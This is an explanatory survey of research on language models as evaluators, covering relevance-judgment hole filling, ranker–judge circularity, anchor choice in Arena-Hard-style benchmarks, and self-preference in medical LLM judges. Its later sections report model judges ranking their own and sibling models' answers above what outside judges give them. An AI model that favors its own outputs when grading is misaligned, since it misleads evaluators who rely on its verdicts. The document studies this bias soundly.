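Abbasiantaeb, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Use Large Language Models to Fill Relevance Judgment Holes?*, studied conversational search, in which the right answer depends on the earlier conversation and the user's preferences. Systems return more varied documents in this setting, so a new system returns more unjudged ones. To simulate the arrival of a new system, they used 28 runs (sets of submitted results) from a 2023 TREC contest. For each run in turn, they removed the judgments of documents that no other run had returned, had a language model judge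 those documents, and checked how far the run moved from its original rank.

With GPT-3.5 as the judge, runs with more holes moved further from their original ranks, while with Llama 3, runs stayed close to their original ranks however many holes they had. Abbasiantaeb and colleagues concluded that filling holes can strongly favor or penalize a new system, depending on which model fills them. A follow-up, *Improving the Reusability of Conversational Search Test Collections* (2025), also found larger shifts with GPT-3.5, and fairer comparisons with a Llama 3.1 model that had seen a few human-judged examples.

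### Why the two studies disagree

One reason is that the models judged different kinds of documents. Upadhyay and colleagues deleted only judgments of documents that assessors had graded as at least related to the query, and kept every "irrelevant" judgment. GPT-3.5 therefore never judged a document that assessors had rejected, so it could not wrongly accept one.

Wrongly accepting irrelevant documents matters a great deal when most of the pool is irrelevant. In a balanced sample from the conversational data, GPT-3.5 accepted 83% of the documents that assessors had called relevant and 29% of those they had called irrelevant. But 89% of the 26,158 documents in the full pool were irrelevant. At the same rates, GPT-3.5 would correctly accept about 2,400 documents and wrongly accept about 6,700, so nearly three out of four documents it accepted would be irrelevant according to the assessors.

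The studies also differed in which systems were missing judgments. Random deletion removes judgments for every system's results, so a judge's errors affect all the systems in similar ways. When a new system is added, only its results are missing judgments, while the older systems' results still have human judgments.

Suppose a judge accepts every relevant document and half the irrelevant ones. Old system A's results are 60% relevant. New system D's are 50% relevant, both inside and outside the pool. The judge would accept 75% of D's documents, since it accepts the relevant half and half of the rest.

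| How the documents are judged | A | D |
|---|---|---|
| People judge everything | 60% | 50% |
| Model restores randomly deleted "relevant" judgments | 60% | 50% |
| Model fills D's holes, 20% of its results | 60% | 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 75 = 55% |
| Model fills D's holes, 60% of its results | 60% | 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 75 = 65% |
| Model judges everything | 80% | 75% |

The same judge looks perfect in the random-deletion test, but it ranks the worse system first once holes make up more than 40% of D's results. If the model judges everything, both scores are too high but the order is right. Abbasiantaeb and colleagues therefore recommend having the model judge the whole pool when a new system has many holes. The human judgments can still be used to estimate the model's leniency and correct for it.

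Rahmani, Siro and colleagues (2025), in *Judging the Judges*, provide more evidence against mixing human and model judgments. They collected 42 sets of model judgments of the same documents. Many of the sets ranked the search systems consistently but differed in how high they scored them. That difference does little harm if one judge grades every system, but it distorts the comparison if a model grades one system and people grade another.

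Kendall's tau also hides the kind of error that Abbasiantaeb and colleagues measured. If one system among 60 moves ten places, tau falls by only about 0.01, but the move could determine whether that system's developers report an advance.

The good result for Llama 3 is hard to interpret. Abbasiantaeb and colleagues attribute it to closer agreement with the assessors, but their own figures don't support this. The version of Llama 3 that filled the holes had a Cohen's kappa of 0.13, against 0.54 for GPT-3.5, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The version that scored 0.73 had been trained on human judgments and wasn't used in the hole-filling test. A judge that rejects almost everything would also have a low kappa, and it would hardly change a run's results, because most documents found by only one system are probably irrelevant. If Llama 3 behaved that way, it only reproduced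 the old default of counting unjudged documents as irrelevant.

### Giving the model human examples

Otero and Parapar (2026), in *Hybrid Pooling with LLMs via Relevance Context Learning*, tested whether human judgments can make it safer to have a model judge the unjudged documents. They used human judgments for the top three documents from each system and had Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, judge those ranked fourth to tenth. They then checked which pairs of systems differed significantly and compared the results with those from the full human judgments. They measured agreement with the Matthews correlation, which is 1 if all the results match and about 0 if they match no better than chance.

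| Judgments used | TREC 2019 | TREC 2020 | TREC-8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only, top three documents | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| People, plus the model without examples | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| People, plus the model with one relevant example | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| People, plus the model with written criteria | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.79 |

Without examples, filling the holes with the model's judgments was worse than leaving them unfilled on all three collections. Showing the model one document that assessors had marked relevant reversed this result on the first two. In the last row, a model read the relevant documents for a query and wrote down what they had in common, and the judging model then applied those criteria. On TREC-8, which has much longer documents, leaving the holes unfilled was still better.

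A larger model might need less help, but there is little sign that models are becoming less lenient. *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments* (2026) found that models judged fewer documents relevant when given a fuller description of what the searcher wanted, but still more than people did. This leniency could make the judgments less useful for testing later systems.

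### Replacing the assessors entirely

Evaluators could avoid mixing human and model judgments by having a model judge every document. *UMBRELA* (2024) presents an open-source tool for this, based on a method from Microsoft's search engine Bing. The tool prompts GPT-4o to grade each document from 0 to 3. The paper also suggests using the tool to fill holes in existing judgments.

TREC tried UMBRELA in a live contest in 2024, with 77 runs from 19 teams. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024) compared the tool's judgments with those of NIST's assessors. The tool was more lenient, marking an average of 108 documents per query irrelevant, while the assessors marked 172. Yet the system rankings based on the two sets of judgments had a tau of 0.89. The study concludes that the tool's judgments "can replace fully manual judgments"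 for measuring systems' overall performance.

The researchers also tested two compromises. In both, assessors judged only the documents that UMBRELA had not rejected, and in one they could also see its grades. Neither brought the ranking closer to the fully manual one. The automatic method covered all 301 queries, while the assessors had time to judge only 27 by the standard method. The new queries came out shortly before the contest, so GPT-4o is unlikely to have seen human judgments for them in training.

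More recently, *NORMASTCU* (Fernandes, Castro and colleagues, 2026) found similar results outside English. Four experts and three language models judged Brazilian legal documents. The models gave higher grades than the experts, but the rankings of 15 search systems based on their grades often had a tau above 0.90 with the experts' combined ranking, and sometimes a model came closer to that ranking than a single expert did. This held for nDCG and for a measure based on the position of the first relevant document. The models were less reliable for precision, the share of the top ten documents that are relevant, probably because a lenient judge accepts most of the top ten from every good system.

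### Weaker agreement among the best systems

A high tau over a whole contest partly reflects easy comparisons between good and bad systems, but researchers who build a new system usually want to know whether it beats the best existing ones. *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (Clarke and Dietz, 2024) reanalysed the 2024 contest and found that tau fell from 0.89 for all the systems to 0.51 for the 20 that people had rated highest. Among those 20, UMBRELA and the assessors disagreed on the order of about one pair in four.

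Some of this drop would occur with any judge. The best systems have similar scores, so small errors can change their order, and only 27 queries had human judgments. A second team of assessors would probably have disagreed with the first on some pairs too, but Clarke and Dietz had no second set of human judgments to measure how many. Their result still means that UMBRELA's ranking is weak evidence that one leading system beats another.

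Otero, Parapar and Barreiro (2025), in *Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, found similar problems when GPT-4 judged documents from five earlier TREC contests. For nDCG, tau was between 0.80 and 0.90, but some runs moved more than 40 places on at least one of the two measures tested. With equal numbers of queries, GPT-4's judgments also produced significant differences for 36% to 67% of the pairs of runs that showed no significant difference under human judgments.

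These figures probably overstate the judge's errors, because GPT-4 and the assessors judged different queries. A system can do better on one set of queries than on another, so even two rankings based on human judgments would differ if they used different queries.

### When the ranker and the judge are the same model

Judging a document and ranking it are nearly the same task, since both require estimating its relevance. If one model does both, the test becomes circular. The ranker puts the documents that the model rates as relevant at the top, and the judge then rates those same documents as relevant, so the score measures the model's agreement with itself.

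Suppose a language model ranks a collection of documents and judges all ten of its top results relevant, while people judge six of them relevant. A rival system returns ten documents, of which people judge eight relevant and the model seven. The rival scores higher than the model by human judgments, 80% to 60%, but lower by the model's judgments, 70% to 100%.

Clarke's team helped demonstrate the risk in the 2024 contest by submitting a run called uwc1, designed to do well with an automatic judge. The team combined the top 20 documents from each of 15 preliminary searches and had GPT-4o, the model behind UMBRELA, grade them. GPT-4o then compared the best ones in pairs, and the team sorted the documents by the results. The run came fifth according to UMBRELA, even though the team had used a different prompt from UMBRELA's, and 28th according to the assessors.

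Developers can cause the same problem without trying to cheat, since a model that judges relevance well is also useful for ranking documents. Clarke and Dietz simulated this by re-sorting every submitted run by UMBRELA's grades. The runs consistently improved according to the human judgments, but UMBRELA's scores no longer distinguished them properly. Tau among the top 60 systems fell from about 0.84 to 0.63, and twelve systems scored above 0.95 under UMBRELA's grades but only 0.68 to 0.72 under human judgments.

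Among the top five systems, tau was −0.40, meaning that seven of the ten pairs were in the wrong order. A random order of five systems would do at least this badly about a quarter of the time, so the result is consistent with UMBRELA ranking these five no better than chance.

Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, looked for a broader preference for rankers based on language models. They had several such rankers reorder the top 100 results of BM25, a traditional word-matching method. For comparison, they built a "perfect" ranking by sorting the same results by the assessors' grades, then made worse versions of it by swapping documents from the top and bottom. They left out unjudged documents, so holes had no effect. The table gives some of the nDCG scores for the 2019 queries.

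| Ranking | Human judgments | Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash as ranker | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Perfect ranking, first and last documents swapped | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Perfect ranking | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The perfect ranking scored well above Gemini 1.5 Flash's ranking when people were the judges, but below it when Gemini 1.5 Pro was the judge. The same happened with rankers built on Google's older T5 models. Balog and colleagues call this a "clear and substantial bias" towards rankers based on language models. They found no such bias towards text that a language model had rewritten.

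The perfect ranking is also circular, however, which makes it an awkward basis for comparison. It was built from the same human grades that were then used to score it at 0.89, so it includes those assessors' quirks and mistakes. Any other judge, including another person, would probably score it lower. BM25 is a fairer comparison because it used neither the human grades nor a language model. Gemini 1.5 Flash leads BM25 by about 0.24 with either judge, which shows no sign of bias toward Gemini, but the lead had little room to grow because scores were already close to the maximum of 1.

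The 2020 queries provide more direct evidence of a bias toward related models. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.699 under the human judgments, behind two rankers built on other Google models, which scored 0.718 and 0.712. All three Gemini judges that gave usable judgments ranked it first. With Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge, Flash's lead over the ranker that people had placed first was statistically significant, while the human judgments showed no significant difference between the two. This bias is much smaller than the reversal of the perfect ranking, but large enough to change which of several good systems appears best.

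Meng and colleagues tested for circularity by using each of eight re-rankers, from three families, to judge all eight. The judges tended to give the highest scores to their own rankings, followed by those of other models in the same family. RankLLaMA-7B and RankLLaMA-13B, for example, each scored its own ranking highest and the other's second. Judges from the two older families, monoT5 and RankLLaMA, rated the third, Rank1, much lower, sometimes close to plain BM25.

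A good overall tau can't rule out circularity, as Rank1 shows. As a judge, it matched the human ranking of TREC systems about as well as UMBRELA did, and better on some collections. It still favored its own family, which the human judgments placed last among the re-rankers. But that family's rankings also contain the most unjudged documents, so we can't tell from the human judgments how much of the higher scores Rank1 gave them is bias and how much comes from relevant documents that nobody had judged.

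Gienapp, Potthast and colleagues (2025), in *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs*, tried to avoid circularity by training a separate judge for each query. Each judge is a copy of monoT5 that learns from one assessor's judgments on that query, so it can't serve as a general-purpose ranker. In a realistic test, they left out whole runs and had the judges fill the holes. The rankings correlated at more than 0.94 with those from the full human judgments (on Spearman's rho, another measure of agreement between rankings). With as few as 128 human judgments per query, the method did better than counting holes as irrelevant, although the advantage shrank as more systems contributed to the pool.

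The method suits well-studied queries best. Gienapp and colleagues tested it only on queries with more than 50 known relevant documents (at least 100 in one collection), and many queries have far fewer. Their judges start from monoT5, one of the re-rankers that favored its own family in Meng and colleagues' tests. Training on an assessor's judgments should weaken that bias, but a search system built on monoT5 might still have an advantage.

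## Arena-Hard: comparing every model with one fixed opponent

Open-ended requests, such as writing a story or designing a program, have no single right answer to grade against, so evaluators often show a judge model two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. Comparing every pair of models takes many judgments because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of models. There are 231 ways to pair 22 models, so testing every pair on 750 prompts takes 173,250 comparisons.

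Popular benchmarks avoid comparing every pair of models by choosing one model as the anchor and comparing each of the others only with it. For 22 models, this requires 15,750 comparisons across 21 pairs. The judge does not compare the other 210 pairs, 91% of the total, so their results must be inferred.

### How the inference works

AlpacaEval compares each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of GPT-4 Turbo, which is also the judge (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, 2024). Arena-Hard, which the research group LMSYS introduced in *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), uses 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. The judge rates each pair of answers twice, with the order swapped, as a clear win, a slight win or a tie. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*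 (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) puts the cost at about $20 per model.

The first Arena-Hard leaderboard used GPT-4-0314, an early version of GPT-4, as its anchor. An anchor's score is 50 by definition, with no margin of error. Only three of the other 35 models scored above 50, and 22 scored below 25.

GPT-4 Turbo scored 82.6 against the anchor, and Claude 3 Opus scored 60.4. Arena-Hard uses the Bradley–Terry model, which predicts the result between two models by dividing one's odds against the anchor by the other's. GPT-4 Turbo's odds were 82.6/17.4, or 4.75, and Claude 3 Opus's were 60.4/39.6, or 1.53. The ratio is 3.1 to 1, so the leaderboard implies that GPT-4 Turbo would score about 76 against Claude 3 Opus, although the judge never compared them.

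Dubois and colleagues used a similar model to predict the result for every pair of systems on AlpacaEval, and used those results to predict the leaderboard for any other anchor. But these predictions all come from comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo, so they can't show whether a different anchor would really give the same ranking.

### Are a judge's preferences transitive?

Inferring how two models compare from their results against the anchor assumes that preferences are transitive, meaning that a judge that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A correct ranking also requires the margins to be consistent. Suppose A beats B on 55% of prompts, A beats the anchor on 70%, and B beats the anchor on 72%. These results are transitive, but the leaderboard ranks B above A.

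*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption that preferences are transitive, using 20 models on AlpacaEval. The first test used four groups of three models. With GPT-4 Turbo as judge, preferences were non-transitive on 4% to 8% of prompts, most often when all three models were about equally good. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker judge, the figure was 21% to 23%.

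Averaged over all the prompts, GPT-4 Turbo's preferences as judge contained no cycles among the 20 models, but the margins were inconsistent. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o each won half of their direct comparisons, yet GPT-4 Turbo won 72% against Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o won 68%. The two models are therefore tied if GPT-4o is the anchor, but four percentage points apart if Claude 3 Opus is.

Xu and colleagues then used each of the 20 models as the anchor in turn. Only 20% of the models kept the same position in all 20 rankings, and two rankings agreed on 61% of positions on average. Xu and colleagues conclude that rankings based on a single anchor are unreliable. But exact position is a strict test, because one model that rises from tenth to fifth moves five others down a place. A win rate over 805 prompts also has a standard error of up to 1.8 points, so closely matched models could swap places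 even with a perfectly transitive judge.

Comparing all pairs improved the ranking only a little. With both methods adjusted for answer length, it raised Kendall's tau with Chatbot Arena's human ranking from 0.82 to 0.86, so four more of the 190 model pairs matched the human order.

### Testing 22 anchors

*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) examined which models make good anchors. The researchers used 22 models and the 750 prompts in Arena-Hard v2.0. Five open language models each judged every pair of models on every prompt, for a total of about 866,000 comparisons. For each judge, the researchers ranked the models once using all the comparisons, then 22 more times using each model in turn as the only anchor. They compared the anchored rankings with the all-pairs ranking and with Chatbot Arena's ranking from September 2025.

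The table shows tau for some of the anchors with DeepSeek-v3 as the judge. The last column is explained below.

| Anchor | Tau with all-pairs ranking | Tau with human ranking | Informative samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.957 | 0.514 | 57.8% |
| o3 Mini | 0.948 | 0.486 | 61.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.905 | 0.581 | 59.0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.844 | 0.571 | 57.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.827 | 0.448 | 50.9% |
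| o3 | 0.818 | 0.324 | 45.5% |
| Average of all 22 | 0.901 | 0.480 | – |

With Gemma 3 27B as the anchor, 5 of the 231 pairs of models were in a different order than in the all-pairs ranking, compared with 21 when o3 was the anchor. The best anchor's ranking agreed with the human ranking on 79% of pairs, and o3's agreed on 66%. A random order would agree on about 50%.

An anchor that reproduces the all-pairs ranking well doesn't necessarily match the human ranking well. Qwen3 235B was third-worst at reproducing the all-pairs ranking but second-best at matching the human one. The all-pairs ranking itself had a tau of only 0.495 with the human ranking, and six of the anchors produced rankings with a higher tau.

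Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that anchors near the top or bottom of the ranking generally did worst and those in the middle did best. The strongest of the 22 models, o3, was the worst anchor by both measures with all five judges. The evidence against any particular weak anchor is less consistent. Llama 4 Maverick was second-worst with DeepSeek-v3 as judge, but better than average with two other judges.

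A smaller test with 11 models on AlpacaEval showed the same pattern. The worst anchor was Falcon 40B, an old and weak model, with a tau of 0.600. The second-worst, at 0.782, was a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo, apparently AlpacaEval's default anchor. As anchors, two mid-ranking models reached 0.964.

### Why extreme anchors tell models apart poorly

If the anchor beats two models on the same prompt, the verdicts don't show which model gave the better answer. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt an informative sample for a pair of models if the two get different verdicts against the anchor. The anchor's informativeness is the share of informative samples across all prompts and model pairs.

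Suppose 21 models are compared with an anchor, and on each prompt a model either beats the anchor or loses to it. If ten models win and 11 lose, the prompt separates 10 × 11, or 110, of the 210 pairs of models. If only one wins, the prompt separates 20 pairs, and if all lose, it separates none. An anchor of middling strength is therefore the most informative, but even it separates only about half the pairs on each prompt.

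The judges in the study could also call ties and distinguish clear wins from slight ones, which raised the highest informativeness to 61%, with o3 Mini as the anchor. The strongest model, o3, beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, but its informativeness was still 45% because some models lost more clearly than others. The study's rankings ignored how clear each win was and counted only wins, ties and losses. Arena-Hard counts a clear win as three wins, as Yorke notes in *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), so a strong anchor may do less damage there than in the study.

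Informativeness also determines how many prompts a benchmark needs. Suppose one model does better than another on 55% of the prompts that separate them, an edge of five points over an even split. To have an 80% chance of detecting that edge at the usual 5% significance level with a one-sided test, evaluators need 617 informative prompts. Dividing by the anchor's informativeness gives the total:

617 / 0.61 ≈ 1,012 prompts with o3 Mini as the anchor

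617 / 0.45 ≈ 1,372 prompts with o3

Arena-Hard v2.0 has 750 prompts, which is too few to detect a five-point edge with either o3 Mini or o3 as the fixed opponent. It has enough to detect a ten-point edge, which takes 251 prompts with o3 Mini and 341 with o3. At an average informativeness of 54%, detecting a five-point edge takes 1,143 prompts with a test that ignores the size of each win and about 930 with one that uses it.

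The judge's inconsistency makes close comparisons even harder. Yorke had GPT-4.1 compare the same answers from GPT-4.1 mini and o3 Mini three times, with the same instructions. On average, the outcome changed on 21% of prompts between two runs. Most of the changes canceled out, so the overall score moved by only about a point. But several models had nearly equal scores, so GPT-4.1 mini ranked 11th, 7th and 11th of 28 models in the three runs.

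### Noise or a shift towards the anchor?

Filling a gap with a reference model's score moves a system's overall score towards the reference model's. An anchor has no such obvious effect, because it supplies no scores for other models. A strong anchor might only add noise by leaving fewer useful prompts, and if so, adding prompts would solve the problem.

A strong anchor might also shift the ranking systematically, because the useful prompts are the ones on which other models can beat it. If o3 were weakest at creative writing, for example, a ranking with o3 as the anchor would mostly measure creative writing. Adding more prompts of the same kinds wouldn't correct this. The shift would favor models that do well where the anchor does badly, which is different from favoring models that resemble it.

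Don-Yehiya and colleagues' results suggest that noise isn't the whole explanation. They repeated the analysis with between 50 and 750 prompts. With more prompts, the average anchored ranking agreed better with the human ranking, and at about 600 it did roughly as well as the all-pairs ranking. The ranking based on o3 still did much worse, even with all 750. Judging by informativeness alone, 750 prompts with o3 should be as informative as about 560 with o3 Mini, which is close to the number the average anchored ranking needed to match the all-pairs ranking.

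That calculation probably overstates o3's informativeness because it counts degrees of losing, which the rankings ignored. The noise could therefore be larger than the calculation suggests. Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 235B are almost equally informative, yet their taus with the all-pairs ranking are 0.957 and 0.844. The number of informative samples can't explain that difference, which could be due to chance or a systematic shift.

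We can't tell from the study whether models that resemble the anchor gain or lose, because tau counts how many pairs of models change order but doesn't identify them. The study's judgments are public, so others could check whether OpenAI's other models rise or fall when o3 is the anchor.

The anchor's own position can shift for a simpler reason. In the study's win-rate method, the anchor's score is its average win rate against all the other models, while each other model's score is its win rate against the anchor alone. On Arena-Hard's first leaderboard, the other models averaged 27.7 against GPT-4-0314, the anchor, so this method would have given GPT-4-0314 a score of 72.3. That would have ranked it above Claude 3 Opus, even though Claude 3 Opus beat it. The method tends to push strong anchors up and weak ones down, but this doesn't explain the poor result for o3, which belongs in first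 place anyway.

### Choosing an anchor

Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the choice of anchor matters about as much as the choice of judge. When the judges compared all pairs, their taus with the human ranking ranged from 0.333 to 0.514, a difference of 0.18. The best and worst anchors differed by 0.18 to 0.31, depending on the judge. This comparison exaggerates the anchor's importance, because the extremes of 22 anchors will usually be further apart than those of five judges. The standard deviation, a fairer measure, is between 0.04 and 0.07 for the anchors and about 0.07 for the judges. This supports the claim that the two matter about equally, but not that the anchor matters more.

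Don-Yehiya and colleagues first advise avoiding an anchor where possible. With three models, comparing all pairs takes three comparisons per prompt, the same as comparing each with an outside anchor. Researchers who want to know whether a new training method beats an existing one can compare the two directly. For a full leaderboard, they recommend choosing an anchor from the middle of similar rankings and reporting its informativeness. A small trial can identify poor candidates. With ten prompts and at least three models, estimates of informativeness correlated above 0.86 with those from the full data.

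Using several anchors also helps, and evaluators can choose opponents as they go, as in a chess tournament. Xu and colleagues propose matching each new model with opponents of similar strength, so that adding a model to a leaderboard of about 20 takes five pairings instead of about 20. The resulting ranking agreed with the human ranking almost as well as one based on comparing all pairs.

A middling model becomes a less useful anchor as newer, stronger models join the leaderboard. Arena-Hard v2.0 uses o3 Mini for its 500 hard prompts, which was the most informative of the 22 anchors in the study. But that version dates from January 2025, so it would be a weak anchor for the best models of late 2026. Evaluators don't always update their anchors. *JudgeArena* (2026), a toolkit for running such benchmarks, still supplies ready-made answers from a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo released in November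 2023.

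## Medical questions: eight models grading one another

A better anchor doesn't help if the judge favors some of the models it compares, and the judge is often one of those models. This is a particular concern in medicine, where researchers often have a language model grade answers because physicians' time is expensive. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) covers 49 studies that used such judges. In 27 of them, all the judges were GPT models, and only two studies tested whether judges overrated their own answers.

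Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) ran that test on eight recent models in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*. Each model answered 620 clinicians' questions, then ranked all eight answers to each question, including its own. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other models ranked them, by an average of 1.22 places.

### Model judges and self-preference

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) helped establish model-graded evaluation. It found that GPT-4 agreed with people about which of two chatbot answers was better more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. It also looked for self-preference, a judge's tendency to rate its own answers higher than their quality warrants. GPT-4's win rate was 10% higher when it was the judge than when people were, and Claude-v1's was 25% higher, but GPT-3.5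 didn't favor itself and the data were too limited to settle whether models show self-preference. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) linked self-preference to a model's ability to recognize its own writing. GPT-4 could tell its own news summaries from those of people and two other models with 73.5% accuracy. When further training changed this ability in GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, their self-preference rose and fell with it.

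A judge that ranks its own answer first may have written the best one. In the medical study, Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of the competing answers. The other judges also ranked Opus first overall, so that figure alone doesn't show extreme bias. A weak model can also be biased toward its own answers and still rank them low. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own answers above only 18.8% of the others, but the other judges ranked Qwen's answers even lower.

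In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) show how misleading the simple comparison can be. They had models from four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) judge pairs of answers from all four. They first compared the support each judge gave its own family's answers with the support it gave the other families'. By this measure, the Qwen judge favored its own family by 16 percentage points and the Yi judge showed no bias. But the measure mostly reflected the quality of the answers (a correlation of 0.95). When they instead compared the support that different judges gave the same family's answers, the Qwen and Yi judges each favored their own family by 7.6 points.

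### Answer Rank Bias

Ansari and colleagues also keep the answer fixed and change the judge. They used questions from Real-POCQi, a collection of what US physicians had typed into OpenEvidence, an AI service for clinicians. One example is what size separates a lung nodule from a lung mass. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered the questions and then served as judges. For each question, each judge received all eight answers at once, in random order and without model names. It scored them on accuracy, clinical utility, quality of sources, ease of checking and completeness, then ranked them from first to eighth without ties. The 620 questions produced 4,960 rankings.

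The main measure is

Answer Rank Bias = average rank from the seven outside judges − rank from the answer's own model

First place is rank 1, so a positive bias means the model ranked its own answer closer to first than the outside judges did. If the outside judges give an answer an average rank of 5 and the model that wrote it gives it a rank of 3, the bias is +2.

To see why answer quality cancels out, write each rank as q + e, where q is the rank the answer deserves and e is the judge's departure from it. The bias is then

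(q + average outside e) − (q + own e) = average outside e − own e

A brilliant answer has a low q and a poor one has a high q, but q disappears in both cases. The outside judges' errors remain, so the result is only as accurate as their judgments.

The table below shows both parts of the measure. If the outside judges' average is O and the bias is B, the model's own judge gives O − B, and the average of all eight judges is O − B/8. The study reports B and the eight-judge average, which are enough to calculate the other two columns.

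| Model | Average rank from its own judge | Average rank from the other seven | Answer Rank Bias | Average rank from all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.73 | 4.67 | +2.94 | 4.30 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.43 | 3.65 | +2.22 | 3.37 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.84 | 4.08 | +1.24 | 3.92 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.04 | 2.01 | +0.97 | 1.89 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.88 | 6.61 | +0.73 | 6.52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.03 | 4.71 | +0.68 | 4.62 |
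| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.82 | 4.47 | +0.65 | 4.39 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.71 | 7.03 | +0.32 | 6.99 |

The average bias is +1.22 places, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.18 to 1.26. An answer can move at most seven places in a list of eight, so this is about 17% of the possible range. All eight individual biases are statistically significant, and correcting for the order in which the judges saw the answers does not change the average. The medical field matters much less than the judge. The bias ranges from 0.91 places in radiology to 1.54 in family medicine, a spread that could easily be due to chance.

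Ansari and colleagues point out that the size of the bias doesn't follow the quality of the answers, and conclude that the bias is a property of the judge. That is probably right for the two GPT models, but the figure for Opus is hard to compare with the others. Outside judges gave Opus an average rank of 2.01, so its bias could not have exceeded 1.01 even if it had ranked itself first every time. Its actual bias was 0.97, close to that limit. A model with mediocre answers could show a larger bias because outside judges would rank it lower.

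The researchers also compared the judges' scores, which gave different results from the ranks. On a scale from 0 to 5, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the outside judges did, probably because it marks all answers strictly. It still ranked its own answers above 93.7% of the competing ones. Strictness doesn't affect ranks because every judge has the same eight places to assign.

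### Removing the rubric and showing the names

The five criteria might have rewarded a style that some models share. As a check, the judges reranked the answers to 100 of the questions on overall quality alone. The average bias was +1.26, and only Qwen 3.8 27B's was no longer clearly above zero. A rubric therefore doesn't seem to cause or remove the bias, though other researchers have tested rubrics with more objective criteria.

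Hiding the models' names doesn't prevent the bias either, since the judges in the main test never saw them. When Ansari and colleagues labeled every answer to 200 of the questions with its model's name, the bias fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places. Labels mattered much more in an earlier study by Panickssery and colleagues. On one of its two sets of news articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred the summary labeled as their own even when the label was false.

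If judges favor their own family's answers without seeing names, they may be responding to familiar wording. Awuni and colleagues measured how predictable each answer was to each judge. On average, a judge gave each word or word fragment in its own family's answers about twice the probability it gave those in other families' answers. Adjusting for predictability reduced the estimated family preference by 61%. That doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference, because good answers might also be more predictable to a model.

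In simulated consultations, the bias was about half as large as for single questions. Ansari and colleagues had the eight models play the physician in 200 teaching cases, while a model from another company, Mistral, played the patient. The judges ranked the conversations after two, four, six and eight turns, and the average bias was +0.57, +0.53, +0.62 and +0.61, respectively. The differences between lengths could be due to chance (p = 0.17). Qwen 3.5 122B fell from first place after two turns to last after eight, but at every length it ranked its own conversations higher than the outside judges did.

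### Models from the same family

A developer can't avoid the problem by having one of its models judge another. On average, judges ranked their own family's two answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. Ansari and colleagues warn that this average includes each model's ranking of its own answer, so it doesn't by itself show whether models also favor the other model in their family.

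The two published averages are enough for an estimate, however. Let s be the advantage an answer gets from its own model, and b the advantage it gets from its sibling, both compared with judges from other families. The family result is the average of the two, so

(s + b)/2 = 1.27

One of the seven outside judges in Answer Rank Bias is the sibling, whose favoritism slightly improves the outside average, so

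s − b/7 = 1.22

Solving these gives s as about 1.39 and b as about 1.16. On average, then, a model's sibling gives its answers more than four-fifths of the advantage that the model itself gives them. Awuni and colleagues' results support this. No judge in their study graded its own answers, but the judges from each of the four families still favored their own family's answers, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

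### From one judge to a panel

If a model is the only judge, it gets the full benefit of its bias, which averages 1.22 places and can decide who wins. Terra gives its own answers an average rank of 1.43. Two answers to the same question can't share a rank, so their ranks add up to at least 3, and no rival can average better than 1.57 from Terra. A benchmark with Terra as its only judge would therefore put Terra first, although outside judges give it an average rank of 3.65, compared with 2.01 for Opus. By similar reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol would come first or second if it were the only judge, but it is fifth by the outside judges' averages.

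On a panel of n equally weighted judges, a model's own vote counts for 1/n of the result. Compared with a panel of outside judges alone, its average rank improves by its Answer Rank Bias divided by n.

| Judges on the panel, including the model itself | Improvement for the average model | Improvement for GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.22 places | 2.94 places |
| 2 | 0.61 | 1.47 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.74 |
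| 8 | 0.15 | 0.37 |

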